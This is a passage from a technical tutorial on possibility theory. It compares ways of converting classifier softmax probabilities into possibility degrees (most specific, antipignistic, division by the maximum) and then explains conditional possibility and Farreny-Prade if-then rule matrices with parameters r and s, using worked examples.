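2. Preserved ranking: one class has a higher degree than another exactly when it has a higher probability, so equally probable classes have equal degrees.
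3. Greatest specificity: among the distributions that meet the first two requirements, the conversion picks the one with the lowest degrees.

Dominance must hold for sets of classes as well as for single classes. The degrees (1, 0.3, 0.1) are at least as high as the three probabilities for the photograph, but they fail this test because "dog or fox" has probability 0.4 and possibility only 0.3. The third requirement prevents needless loss of information. For example, (1, 0.99, 0.98) dominates p and preserves its ranking, but retains almost no other information about it.

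Zadeh had used a looser standard, measuring the consistency of π with p by the sum of the products π_i·p_i. This sum reaches its maximum of 1 whenever every class with a positive probability has degree 1. As Levray points out, total ignorance, which gives every class degree 1, therefore always reaches the maximum.

### The most specific transformation

Number the classes from most to least probable, so that p_1 ≥ p_2 ≥ … ≥ p_n, and suppose for the moment that no two probabilities are equal. Now take the event that the true class has rank i or a lower rank. Its probability is p_i + … + p_n. Its possibility is the highest degree among these classes, which is π_i because the conversion preserves the ranking. Dominance therefore requires π_i to be at least p_i + … + p_n. The lowest degrees that satisfy this for every i are

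π_i = p_i + p_{i+1} + … + p_n

For the photograph, this gives 1 for cat, 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for fox.

Dominance must also hold for the remaining events, such as "cat or fox". Let i be the rank of the most probable class in an event A. Every class in A is ranked i-th or below, so P(A) is at most p_i + … + p_n. This sum is π_i, which equals Π(A). The formula therefore satisfies dominance for all events, and no other ranking-preserving conversion that does so can give any class a lower degree.

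By the same argument, a conversion that preserves the ranking satisfies dominance exactly when each of its degrees is at least as high as the corresponding degree in the most specific conversion, which gives a quick test for other formulas.

Without the ranking requirement, several answers would be equally good. For example, the degrees 0.6 for cat, 0.9 for dog and 1 for fox also dominate p, and lowering any of them would break dominance or normalisation. But they make the fox the most possible animal, although it is the least probable.

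Dubois and Prade also value the most specific transformation for comparing how peaked two probability distributions are. It converts the output (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (1, 0.5, 0.2), and the output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (1, 0.4, 0.1). The first result is less specific, so the first output has higher entropy. Dubois and Prade report that the same holds for every other entropy measure, provided that the two distributions rank the classes in the same order.

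### The antipignistic transformation

The owner of the cat flap used the pignistic transformation to turn the possibility degrees (1, 0.7, 0.3) into the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The antipignistic transformation turns these probabilities back into the possibility degrees. Dubois and Prade introduced it in 1983, though the name dates from 2020.

To derive it, write the pignistic transformation as a formula, in which π_j − π_{j+1} is the weight shared by the j most possible classes:

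p_i = Σ_{j≥i} (π_j − π_{j+1}) / j, where π_{n+1} = 0

The sums for p_i and p_{i+1} differ only in the term for j = i. Subtracting one from the other therefore gives p_i − p_{i+1} = (π_i − π_{i+1})/i, or

π_i − π_{i+1} = i·(p_i − p_{i+1})

Adding up these differences from rank i to rank n, with p_{n+1} = 0, gives the antipignistic transformation:

π_i = i·p_i + p_{i+1} + … + p_n

For the photograph, dog has degree 2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7 and fox has degree 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The formula is the same as π_i = Σ_j min(p_j, p_i), since the i most probable classes each contribute p_i and every other class contributes its own probability. This form doesn't require sorting the classes.

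The top class has degree p_1 + … + p_n = 1, so the result is normalised. The equation for the differences shows that π_i exceeds π_{i+1} exactly when p_i exceeds p_{i+1}, so the conversion preserves the ranking. Dominance follows from the quick test, because the antipignistic degree equals the most specific degree plus (i − 1)·p_i, which is never negative.

The two formulas also differ in where the softmax vector lies within the credal set. The degrees (1, 0.4, 0.1) limit the probability of fox to 0.1 and the probability of dog and fox together to 0.4. The softmax vector reaches both limits, so it is a corner of the credal set. A small error in the softmax numbers can therefore leave the correct probabilities outside the bounds. Under (1, 0.7, 0.3), the limits are 0.3 and 0.7, and the softmax vector is well below both.

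### How certain the top class becomes

The necessity of the top class is 1 minus the highest degree among the other classes, or 1 − π_2. Under the most specific transformation this is

1 − (p_2 + … + p_n) = p_1

Under the antipignistic transformation it is

1 − (2p_2 + p_3 + … + p_n) = p_1 − p_2

Certainty is therefore the top probability under one conversion and the top probability minus the second-highest under the other. For the photograph, these values are 0.6 and 0.3.

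The difference matters when a classifier splits most of the probability between two classes. For the outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the most specific transformation makes the top class certain to degree 0.6. The antipignistic transformation gives 0.2 for the first output, where one other class has all the remaining probability, and 0.5 for the second, where four classes share it equally.

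The antipignistic necessity of any other event is also a kind of margin. To compute it, we find how much the probability of each class in the event exceeds that of the most probable class outside it, count negative amounts as zero, and add up the results. For "cat or dog", the most probable class outside the event is fox, so the necessity is (0.6 − 0.1) + (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.7. Dubois and Prade regard this as an intuitive account of certainty, since an event is certain only to the extent that its members are more probable than the alternatives.

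In *П-NeSy*, Baaj and Marquis apply both formulas to two outputs with ten classes. One output is confident, with 0.91 for the top class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The antipignistic transformation gives each of the nine a degree of 0.10, and the most specific one gives them degrees of at most 0.09, so certainty in the top class is 0.90 or 0.91. The other output is much more ambiguous:

| Rank | Probability | Most specific | Antipignistic |
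|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Certainty in the top class is now 0.15 or 0.01, depending on the formula. The least probable class has a possibility degree of 0.05 under one formula and 0.50 under the other.

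Baaj and Marquis give an example of the confident output typical of a neural network. Their network, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, gave one image a probability of 0.9742 of being a 0 and 0.0237 of being a 5, with almost nothing for the other digits. The possibility degree for 5 is then about 0.026 or 0.050, depending on the formula. In an easy task, the choice of formula therefore changes little for most images and matters mainly for those where the network's output is less confident.

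### Dividing by the largest probability

A simpler conversion is π_i = p_i / p_1. For a softmax output this equals exp(z_i − z_1), because the softmax denominator cancels, so each degree depends only on how far the class's raw score lies below the top score. The conversion keeps the ratios between probabilities, and dividing the degrees by their sum reverses it.

Researchers have different ideas about what a conversion from probabilities (p) to possibility degrees (π) should preserve. *Probability-Possibility Transformation*, by Ben Slimen, Ayachi and Ben Amor, sets out the assumptions of the systems scientist George Klir. Klir held that each degree should be a function of p_i / p_1, where p_1 is the largest probability, that π and p should contain the same amount of uncertainty, and that each class's degree should be at least as high as its probability. In *Probability-Possibility Transformation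 under Perspective of Random-fuzzy Dual Interpretation of Unknown Uncertainty*, Mei, Li and colleagues recognise information preservation as the only principle. They argue that the same unknown uncertainty can be interpreted as randomness or as fuzziness, so a conversion should carry over the information in the distribution. They consider dividing by the maximum the right way to do this.

Neither argument requires dominance for sets of classes, and this conversion can violate it badly. Suppose one class has probability 0.30 and seven others have 0.10 each. Each of the seven gets a possibility degree of 0.10/0.30 = 1/3, so the event that one of them is correct also has possibility 1/3, although its probability is 0.70. The necessity of the top class is then 2/3, more than twice its probability. The most specific transformation (with equal degrees for equal probabilities) gives the top class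 a necessity of 0.30, and the antipignistic one gives it 0.20.

Dividing by the maximum doesn't always violate dominance. In the photograph example, "dog or fox" has probability 0.4 and possibility 0.5. Dubois and Prade prove that with three classes, the method violates dominance exactly when p_1 is above 0.5 and p_2 is below p_1(1 − p_1). The output (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) meets both conditions, and its two lower classes together have probability 0.4 but possibility 1/3. With more classes, dominance can fail even when p_1 is far below 0.5, as in the example with eight classes.

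Klir also proposed π_i = (p_i / p_1)^α, with an exponent α between 0 and 1 that raises the lower degrees. In the eight-class example, dominance holds if α is at most about 0.32. But Klir's aim was to give π the same amount of uncertainty as p, which does not guarantee that α is small enough for dominance. Ben Slimen and colleagues call that aim debatable because it assumes that the uncertainty of probabilities and possibilities can be measured on a common scale.

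Dubois and Prade accept dividing by the maximum when the numbers are likelihoods, as with the ten coin tosses of Löhr and colleagues. A softmax output is supposed to give the probability of each class given the image, whereas a likelihood is the probability of the image given the class. However, if all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the two proportional, so p_i / p_1 is the relative likelihood of class i. On this interpretation, the 1/3 in the eight-class example compares how well two classes explain the image. It doesn't limit how often the less probable classes are correct, so bounds on probabilities require another formula.

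### Ties and near-ties

The formula for the most specific transformation wrongly assigns different degrees to classes with equal probabilities. In the confident example, nine classes each have a probability of 0.01, but Baaj and Marquis report degrees of 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 and so on down to 0.01. Which class gets which degree depends only on the order in which the program lists the classes.

The remedy is to group tied classes. Each class then gets the total probability of all classes that are no more probable than itself:

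π_i = sum of p_j over all classes j with p_j ≤ p_i

All nine classes now have a degree of 0.09. Del Acebo, Alizadeh-Q and Hossayni (2020), in *A generalization of the symmetrical and optimal probability-to-possibility transformations*, note that the ungrouped formula gives a more specific result, but that the result isn't unique and can't give two classes the same degree. For a fair coin, the ungrouped formula makes whichever of heads or tails is listed first certain to degree 0.5, while the grouped formula gives both sides a possibility degree of 1.

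Exact ties are rare in softmax outputs, but near-ties are common, and grouping doesn't help with them. If the coin's probabilities change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.501, 0.499), the grouped formula changes the degrees from (1, 1) to (1, 0.499), whereas the antipignistic transformation changes them only to (1, 0.998). If the probabilities then change to (0.499, 0.501), the grouped formula moves the certainty of 0.501 from heads to tails. Del Acebo and colleagues consider the main drawback of the most specific transformation to be that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can cause a large change in the degrees.

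They propose a family of formulas between the two, with a parameter m that is at least 1:

π_i = Σ_j p_j · min(1, (p_i / p_j)^m)

With m = 1 this is the antipignistic transformation, and as m grows it approaches the grouped version of the most specific transformation. For the photograph, m = 2 gives (1, 0.55, 0.15). For the output (0.501, 0.499), the lower degree is about 0.98 with m = 10 and 0.83 with m = 100, so the change near a tie becomes steeper as m grows but remains continuous for any finite m.

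To measure how much specificity each value of m retains, del Acebo and colleagues divided the sum of the most specific degrees by the sum of the degrees from their formula. They did this for 100 probability distributions over 1,000 outcomes, each estimated from 250,000 random draws. The average ratio rose from 0.51 for m = 1 to 0.64 for m = 10 when the outcomes were about equally frequent, and from 0.51 to 0.92 when a few outcomes were much more frequent than the rest, as with words in a language. So a moderate m recovers most of the specificity if the probabilities are very unequal, as they usually are in a softmax output.

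### What a conversion cannot add

All the conversions above preserve the ranking of the classes, except that the ungrouped formula orders tied classes arbitrarily. They therefore don't change the predictions or accuracy of a classifier that is used alone and outputs the class with the highest value.

The conversion also does not add the information about epistemic uncertainty that a softmax output lacks. After the antipignistic transformation, the probability of a cat has the bounds 0.3 and 1. The width of this interval comes from the formula, even though a cautious person with little information might give similar bounds. We can recover p exactly from π, so the possibility degrees contain the same information as the softmax output.

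For example, both the antipignistic transformation and the grouped formula turn the uniform output (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) into (1, 1, 1), which represents total ignorance, even if the network has correctly learned that the three outcomes are equally frequent.

A conversion that preserves the ranking of the classes may still change the ranking of events. For the output (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), "cat" has probability 0.4 and "not a cat" has 0.6. The most specific transformation gives (1, 0.6, 0.25), so "cat" has possibility 1 and "not a cat" has 0.6. Levray proves that every conversion that preserves the class ranking has this problem when the top class has a probability below 1/2.

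The conversion can change the answer when a system combines several outputs. Suppose two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the network independently gives each image a probability of 0.6 of being a 0. Two zeros have probability 0.36, and exactly one 1 has probability 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, so the most probable sum of the digits is 1. In possibility theory, two zeros have degree 1. Each of the two ways to get exactly one 1 has degree 0.4 under the most specific transformation and 0.8 under the antipignistic one. A sum of 1 has the same degree, because possibility theory takes the maximum of the two cases instead of adding them. The most possible sum is therefore 0, which differs from the most probable sum even though two zeros are the most plausible pair in both theories.

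### Converting before or after combining

With several uncertain quantities, one can either convert their joint probability distribution or convert the separate distributions and then combine the degrees, and the results may differ. Ben Slimen and colleagues show this with two variables, A and B. A takes the values a1 and a2 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. B has three values, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 given a1, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 given a2.

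The table shows the joint probabilities, their antipignistic transformation, and the possibility degrees obtained by converting each distribution separately and combining the results by minimum or product.

| Outcome | Joint probability | Joint converted | Separate, minimum | Separate, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, b1 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a1, b2 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| a1, b3 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
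| a2, b1 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| a2, b2 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| a2, b3 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

Suppose we learn that B has the value b2. Then a1 has a higher joint probability than a2 (0.18 against 0.12), and also a higher possibility degree when the joint probabilities are converted (0.80 against 0.62). But if we convert the probabilities separately and take the minimum of the resulting degrees, a2 ranks higher (0.8 against 0.7). Ben Slimen and colleagues conclude that existing conversions are unsuitable for turning probabilistic networks into possibilistic ones.

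Using the product avoids the reversal here, although the degrees still differ from those of the converted joint distribution. But if one uses the most specific transformation in the same example, the product still produces a reversal, giving (a1, b3) a degree of 0.10 and the more probable pair (a2, b3) a degree of 0.08.

When possibility degrees are combined with the minimum, no ranking-preserving conversion can avoid such reversals. Levray shows this with two independent variables, which could be the classes of two separate images. Suppose the left image has probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.15 for classes 1 to 4, and the right image has 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4. The probability that both images show class 1 is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, and the probability that both show class 2 is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But the minimum for class 1 is the degree converted from 0.15, and the minimum for class 2 is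 the degree converted from 0.2, which must be higher because the conversion preserves ranking.

The neuro-symbolic system of Baaj and Marquis converts the output for each image separately. Converting the joint distribution instead would take a lot of computation, since eight images with ten classes each have 100 million joint outcomes. Mei and colleagues defend dividing by the maximum, but they also accept that probabilistic and possibilistic calculations generally diverge even when they start from the same information. Converted degrees may still be useful inputs for rules, but we can't treat the conclusions as approximations of probabilistic results.

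### Specificity or invertibility

Baaj and Marquis recommend choosing a conversion mainly by how specific the result needs to be. In their view, the main drawback of the most specific transformation is that it has no inverse, so information cannot be sent from the rules back to the network.

Del Acebo and colleagues give an inverse for the grouped version, which subtracts the next lower degree from each degree and divides the difference by the number of classes that share the degree. This turns (1, 0.4, 0.1) back into (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The inverse works for every possibility distribution that the transformation can produce, but there are many that it can't produce. For example, applying the inverse to (1, 0.9, 0.2) gives (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), which makes dog the most probable class although cat is the most possible.

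The inverse of the antipignistic transformation, by contrast, accepts every normalised possibility distribution and preserves its ranking. For example, it turns (1, 0.9, 0.2) into roughly (0.52, 0.42, 0.07). Feedback requires an inverse that accepts every such distribution, because the rules may call for degrees that no softmax output could have produced. Combining the two methods does not solve the problem. If we convert the photograph's output with the most specific transformation and convert it back with the pignistic one, the probability of a cat rises from 0.6 to 0.78 without any new evidence.

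When nothing has to be passed back to the network, the most specific transformation has tighter bounds, but its degrees jump near ties. The choice of transformation can affect even rules that use only the order of the degrees, because these rules compare degrees from different images. Suppose the network outputs probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for one image and (0.55, 0.45, 0) for another. The runner-up classes have degrees of 0.5 and 0.45 under the most specific transformation, but 0.8 and 0.9 under the antipignistic one. If a rule takes the minimum of these two degrees, its result comes from the second image under the most specific transformation and from the first under the antipignistic one.

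## Conditional possibility and the two parameters of an if-then rule

A program that has possibility degrees for which animal is in a photograph can apply rules to them, such as "if the animal is a pet, it wears a collar". The premise p is "the animal is a pet", which covers cats and dogs but not foxes. The conclusion q is "it wears a collar", and ¬q means "not q". The rule is uncertain because some pets have no collar. Possibility theory expresses this uncertainty with a conditional possibility, the possibility of one event given another.

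### Conditioning by minimum and by product

In probability theory, P(p and q) = P(q | p)·P(p). Conditional possibility satisfies an equation of the same form, with either a minimum or a product on the right-hand side:

Π(p and q) = min(Π(q | p), Π(p))

Π(p and q) = Π(q | p)·Π(p)

Suppose Π(p) = 0.8 and Π(p and ¬q) = 0.4. The product form gives Π(¬q | p) = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The minimum form gives Π(¬q | p) = 0.4, the only number whose minimum with 0.8 is 0.4. The certainty of q given p, N(q | p) = 1 − Π(¬q | p), is therefore 0.5 with the product and 0.6 with the minimum.

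The minimum form doesn't always have a unique solution. In this example Π(p and q) must be 0.8, because Π(p) is the larger of Π(p and q) and Π(p and ¬q). Any value of Π(q | p) from 0.8 to 1 then satisfies the equation. Dubois and Prade choose the largest, 1, because it is the least specific. The minimum-based conditional possibility of q given p is therefore Π(p and q) if this is below Π(p), and 1 otherwise.

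The minimum form works on an ordinal scale, because it only compares degrees and returns one of them or 1. The product form needs a numerical scale on which ratios have a meaning. On a scale with only the levels 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, the ratio 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 has no level. Under the product form, the order of two rules can also depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose a second rule has a conditional possibility of failure of 0.45 and a premise with possibility 1. The first rule is then more likely to be the weaker one, since 0.5 is above 0.45. If we relabel 0.8 as 0.9, the original degrees keep their order, but the ratio falls to 0.44 and the comparison reverses. Under the minimum form, the first rule has 0.4 and the second 0.45 with either labelling, so their order does not change.

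A drawback of the minimum form is that it can jump. If Π(p and ¬q) rises from 0.79 to 0.8 in the example, Π(¬q | p) rises from 0.79 to 1, whereas the ratio rises from about 0.99 to 1. Baaj and Marquis use the minimum form in their neuro-symbolic system, and so does the rest of this section, except where it mentions the product.

### The rule matrix

The conclusion q can be true together with p or together with ¬p. By the max axiom, its possibility is the larger of the possibilities of these two cases. Writing π(q) for the possibility of the statement q, and applying the minimum form to each case, we get

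π(q) = max( min(π(q | p), π(p)), min(π(q | ¬p), π(¬p)) )

The law of total probability has the same structure, with products in place of minima and a sum in place of the maximum:

P(q) = P(q | p)·P(p) + P(q | ¬p)·P(¬p)

Farreny and Prade (1986), in *Default and Inexact Reasoning with Possibility Degrees*, used this idea to reason with uncertain facts and rules by means of minima and maxima alone. Their method describes a rule by a matrix of four conditional possibilities, two of which are fixed at 1:

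| | given p | given ¬p |
|---|---|---|
| q | 1 | s |
| ¬q | r | 1 |

The parameter r is the possibility that the conclusion fails when the premise holds (in this example, that a pet has no collar). The parameter s is the possibility that the conclusion holds when the premise fails (in this example, that a fox wears a collar). "If p then q" is thus certain to degree 1 − r, and "if ¬p then ¬q" is certain to degree 1 − s.

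To apply the rule, one multiplies the matrix by the column (π(p), π(¬p)), using max-min composition, which is matrix multiplication with minimum in place of product and maximum in place of sum. The row for q gives

π(q) = max(π(p), min(s, π(¬p)))

This can be simplified, because the premise degrees are normalised and at least one of them is 1. If π(¬p) = 1, the inner minimum is s. If π(p) = 1, the whole expression is 1, whatever s is. In both cases the result equals max(π(p), s). The same argument works for ¬q, so the rule reduces to two formulas:

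π(q) = max(π(p), s)

π(¬q) = max(π(¬p), r)

Subtracting the second one from 1 gives the certainty of the conclusion:

N(q) = 1 − max(π(¬p), r) = min(N(p), 1 − r)

The conclusion is therefore exactly as certain as the premise or the rule, whichever is less certain. Likewise, N(¬q) = min(N(¬p), 1 − s).

### Parameters as thresholds

Let r = 0.5 and s = 0.3, and suppose that the premise has the degrees (1, 0.2), so the animal is a pet with certainty 0.8. Then π(q) = max(1, 0.3) = 1 and π(¬q) = max(0.2, 0.5) = 0.5, and the animal wears a collar with certainty 0.5. Lowering r makes the rule more certain, but beyond a certain point this no longer helps:

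| r | π(q) | π(¬q) | N(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The parameter r acts as a threshold. Doubt about the premise affects the result only when it exceeds r, and r then has no effect. The value of s doesn't matter in this example because π(p) is 1, but it does when the animal is probably not a pet. For the premise degrees (0.2, 1), the rule gives π(q) = max(0.2, 0.3) = 0.3 and π(¬q) = 1, so the conclusion that the animal has no collar has certainty 0.7.

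Because of the threshold, two different conversions from softmax probabilities can lead to the same certainty. For the photograph with p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the possibility of a fox is 0.3 under the antipignistic transformation and 0.1 under the most specific one. With r = 0.5, the certainty of a collar is 0.5 under both, but with r = 0.2, it is 0.7 under the antipignistic transformation and 0.8 under the most specific one.

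A probabilistic rule has no such thresholds. If P(q | p) = 0.9, P(q | ¬p) = 0.2 and P(p) = 0.8, then

P(q) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76

Raising P(q | p) to 0.99 raises the result to about 0.83, and changing either of the other two numbers also changes it. The calculation also requires knowing how often foxes wear collars. Without P(q | ¬p), we can only conclude that P(q) lies between 0.72 and 0.92. The possibilistic rule gives the same N(q) for every value of s, so someone who knows nothing about foxes can set s to 1 and still draw a conclusion about pets.

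### Equivalence and the two fixed 1s

If r = s = 0, the rule and its converse are both fully certain, so p and q are equivalent and the two formulas become π(q) = π(p) and π(¬q) = π(¬p). Baaj and Marquis use such rules in an example with two images that each show a 0 or a 1. One rule is "if the first image shows a 0, the pair of digits is (0, 0) or (0, 1)". Its converse is also true, so both parameters should be 0.

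A rule can be fully certain without being an equivalence. "If the animal is a pet, it is a mammal" has no exceptions among cats and dogs, so r = 0. But s should be 1, meaning the rule gives no information when the premise is false. Setting s = 0 would imply that a fox, which is not a pet, is not a mammal.

Normalisation requires each column of the matrix to contain a 1, but the 1 can be in either row. Fixing it at q in the column for p assumes that nothing counts against the conclusion when the premise holds. If pets usually had no collar, the rule would need "no collar" as its conclusion. Fixing it at ¬q in the column for ¬p assumes that it is fully possible for the conclusion to be false when the premise is false. This assumption is wrong for "mammal" in the example, since foxes are mammals too. With premise degrees of (1, 0.2), the rule gives "mammal" a certainty of only 0.8, although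 every animal it could be is a mammal. Using the column (1, 0) for ¬p would give the correct certainty of 1.

### The same rule in possibilistic logic

Possibilistic logic, which extends ordinary logic by giving each statement a minimum degree of certainty, offers a justification for the fixed 1s. In ordinary logic, "if p then q" means "¬p or q", which is false only when p is true and q is false. If the statement is certain to degree 1 − r, the combination "p and ¬q" therefore has a possibility of at most r. In the same way, "if ¬p then ¬q" with certainty 1 − s limits the possibility of "¬p and q" to s. Neither statement limits the other two combinations. The least specific distribution that satisfies both statements has the degrees 1, r, s and 1, which are the entries of the matrix. The fixed 1s are appropriate when the two statements are all one knows about the relation between p and q.

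In possibilistic logic, if p is certain to degree α and "if p then q" is certain to degree β, then q is certain to at least degree min(α, β). This matches N(q) = min(N(p), 1 − r). Farreny and Prade also treat the reverse inference, from a false conclusion to a false premise. If we are certain to degree 0.9 that a pet wears a collar, and to degree 0.6 that a particular animal has none, then we can be certain to degree 0.6 that the animal isn't a pet.

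However, the certainty of "¬p or q" can differ from the certainty of q given p. In the opening example, with Π(p) = 0.8 and Π(p and ¬q) = 0.4, both are 0.6. Now suppose that Π(p) falls to 0.4 and Π(p and ¬q) stays at 0.4. "¬p or q" is still certain to degree 0.6, but only because p has low possibility. Given p, ¬q is fully possible, so N(q | p) = 0. The conditional degree is the relevant one for a rule that will be used when p turns out to be true.

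### Rules with exceptions

"Birds fly" is a default rule, a general rule with exceptions that it doesn't list. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Coping with the Limitations of Rational Inference*, translate "normally q given p" into the condition

Π(p and q) > Π(p and ¬q)

This is equivalent to N(q | p) > 0, so a default implies that r is below 1 but not how far below. In probability theory, the corresponding inequality means that P(q | p) is above 1/2. Two properties can each have a conditional probability above 1/2 while their conjunction does not, as in the lottery paradox, but possibilistic defaults don't have this problem.

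Ordinary rule matrices don't handle exceptions well. Suppose "if it is a bird, it flies" has r = 0.2, "if it is a penguin, it does not fly" has r = 0.1, and the animal is certainly a penguin and therefore a bird. The bird rule gives flying the degree 1 and not flying 0.2. The penguin rule gives flying 0.1 and not flying 1. Taking the smaller degree for each outcome leaves 0.1 for flying and 0.2 for not flying. Both degrees are low, so the combined information is contradictory.

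Defaults avoid this contradiction by constraining a single distribution. There are three constraints: birds normally fly, penguins normally don't, and a penguin that isn't a bird has possibility 0. The least specific distribution gives each remaining case the highest rank that these constraints allow:

| Animal | flies | does not fly |
|---|---|---|
| not a bird | 1 | 1 |
| bird, but not a penguin | 1 | 2/3 |
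| penguin | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Birds that don't fly, including penguins, must rank below other birds that do, and flying penguins must rank lower still. We can label these three ranks 1, 2/3 and 1/3 from highest to lowest, since only their order matters. For a bird, flying has possibility 1 and not flying has 2/3, so we conclude that it flies. If we then learn that it is a penguin, flying has possibility 1/3 and not flying has 2/3, so we conclude that it doesn't fly. Logicians call this reasoning nonmonotonic because new information can overturn a conclusion. Dubois and Prade, in *Possibilistic Logic, Preferential Models, Non-Monotonicity and Related Issues*, show that conditional possibility has all the standard properties of a well-behaved nonmonotonic inference.

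The choice of the least specific distribution affects which conclusions follow from a rule. Taken alone, "birds fly" is compatible with a distribution in which red birds normally don't fly, as long as flying birds of other colours rank highest. Benferhat and colleagues show that a system therefore can't conclude that red birds fly if it accepts only what holds in every compatible distribution. The least specific distribution gives the expected conclusion that red birds fly, because no rule mentions colour and so the distribution doesn't depend on it.

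Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Prade (2006), in *Possibilistic Handling of Uncertain Default Rules*, warn against treating a rule's priority as its certainty. On this view, the ranks should not be used to set r, even though they give N(flies | bird) = 1/3 and N(does not fly | penguin) = 2/3 in the table. A more specific rule should take priority, but it may be less certain. For example, "Antarctic birds fly" is less certain than "birds fly" because so many Antarctic birds are penguins, but it is still the right rule for a bird in Antarctica.

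*Automated Reasoning Using Possibilistic Logic* illustrates the risk. This 2013 paper first concludes with certainty 0.8 that a bird called Tweety flies. After adding the fact that Tweety lives in Antarctica, it concludes with certainty 0.9 that Tweety does not fly. The method chooses the more certain of two conflicting rules, which gives the intended answer here because 0.9 is above 0.8. If the Antarctic rule had a certainty of only 0.7, the method would choose the general rule instead.

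Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Prade keep the two separate by giving each default its own certainty level and handling the exceptions beforehand. For the defaults "birds fly" and "young birds do not fly", one of their methods rewrites the general rule as "birds that are not young fly". It also assumes that a bird isn't young unless this contradicts the known facts. A simpler method discards every rule at or below the priority level where the conflict occurs, which can remove unrelated rules (the "drowning effect"). For a young bird, it would discard "birds fly" but also "birds have legs", which has the same priority but isn't involved in the conflict.

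### Why r is not an error rate

Reading r = 0.1 as "one pet in ten has no collar" can make the rule's conclusion too low to be an upper bound on the probability. Suppose that one pet in ten has no collar, that the animal is a pet with probability 0.8 and otherwise a fox, and that no fox wears a collar. The probability of no collar is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. With premise degrees (1, 0.2) and r = 0.1, the rule gives "no collar" a possibility of only max(0.2, 0.1) = 0.2. The conclusion violates dominance even though the premise degrees dominate the probabilities of the premise and the rule's degrees (1, 0.1) dominate those of a collar given a pet. The collar can be missing in two ways whose probabilities add up, but the maximum keeps only the larger degree. The product form of conditioning also gives 0.2.

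The error is small when one risk is much larger than the other. Dubois and Prade describe Spohn's interpretation, in which degrees stand for orders of magnitude of very small probabilities. If the premise is wrong once in 100 cases and the rule fails once in 10,000, the total risk is about 0.0101, which has the same order of magnitude as the larger risk. On this interpretation, r gives only the order of magnitude of an error rate.

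Even for a single rule with a certain premise, a failure rate doesn't determine r. If one pet in ten has no collar, the most specific transformation turns the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) into r = 0.1, and the antipignistic one turns them into r = 0.2. If half of all pets have no collar, and equally probable outcomes get equal degrees, both outcomes have possibility 1, so r = 1 and the rule has no certainty.

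### Obtaining r and s from an expert

To set r, an expert has to judge how strongly the premise rules out the conclusion being false. In the example, the expert judges how surprising a pet without a collar would be, and can choose the answer from a short list of levels. Setting s requires a separate judgement about animals that aren't pets.

An example that Farreny and Prade published in 1989 shows typical answers. Baaj (2021), in *Possibilistic Rule-Based System*, reproduces its rules for career advice:

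| Rule | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| If a person likes meeting people, recommend professor, businessman, lawyer or doctor | 0.3 | 1 |
| If a person is fond of creation or inventions, recommend engineer, public researcher or architect | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| If a person is a professor or a researcher, the salary is rather low | 0.7 | 1 |

Of the three rules, only the one about creative people also supports a conclusion when its premise is false. If someone is certainly not fond of creation, the three creative professions are unsuitable with certainty 0.8. The salary rule is weak in both directions, and the certainty of its conclusion can never exceed 0.3.

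Although r needs only an ordinal scale, it must share that scale with the premise, because the formula max(π(¬p), r) compares the two. This is hard to ensure when the premise degrees come from a neural network. If the expert chooses r = 0.2 for the collar rule, a pet without a collar is less possible than a fox under the antipignistic transformation, which gives the fox 0.3, but more possible under the most specific one, which gives it 0.1. An expert is unlikely to have had either transformation in mind when choosing r. The value of r also depends on the form of conditioning. In the opening example, the same knowledge gives r = 0.4 with the minimum and r = 0.5 with the product.

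In *Conditional Constraints, Implication Based Rules, and Possibilistic Rule Bases*, Weisbrod and Spott describe a further difficulty with how people write rules. In fuzzy control, which uses rules with vague terms to steer machines, the rule "if the input is low, the output is low" supports low outputs without excluding others. As a possibilistic rule, the same sentence excludes every output that isn't low, so an input between "low" and "medium" can trigger two rules that together exclude every output. Weisbrod and Spott blame confusion between these two readings for the lack of practical applications of possibilistic rules. They recommend asking which inputs would rule out each possible output, and writing rules of the form "if the input is low, the output is not high". When no expert can answer such questions, r and s can be estimated from examples.

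## Inference with several rules by max-min operations

A rule system usually has several rules about the same question and must combine their conclusions. Farreny and Prade's career-advice example has rules for people who like meeting others and for people who like creation or inventions. Another rule, with r = 0.3 and s = 1, recommends that anyone who wants job security and likes intellectual speculation become a professor or a public researcher.

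### From compound premises to one distribution

The premise of the job-security rule has two parts, p₁ ("looks for job security") and p₂ ("is fond of intellectual speculation"). The degrees of the whole premise are

π(p₁ and p₂) = min(π(p₁), π(p₂))

π(not both) = max(π(¬p₁), π(¬p₂))

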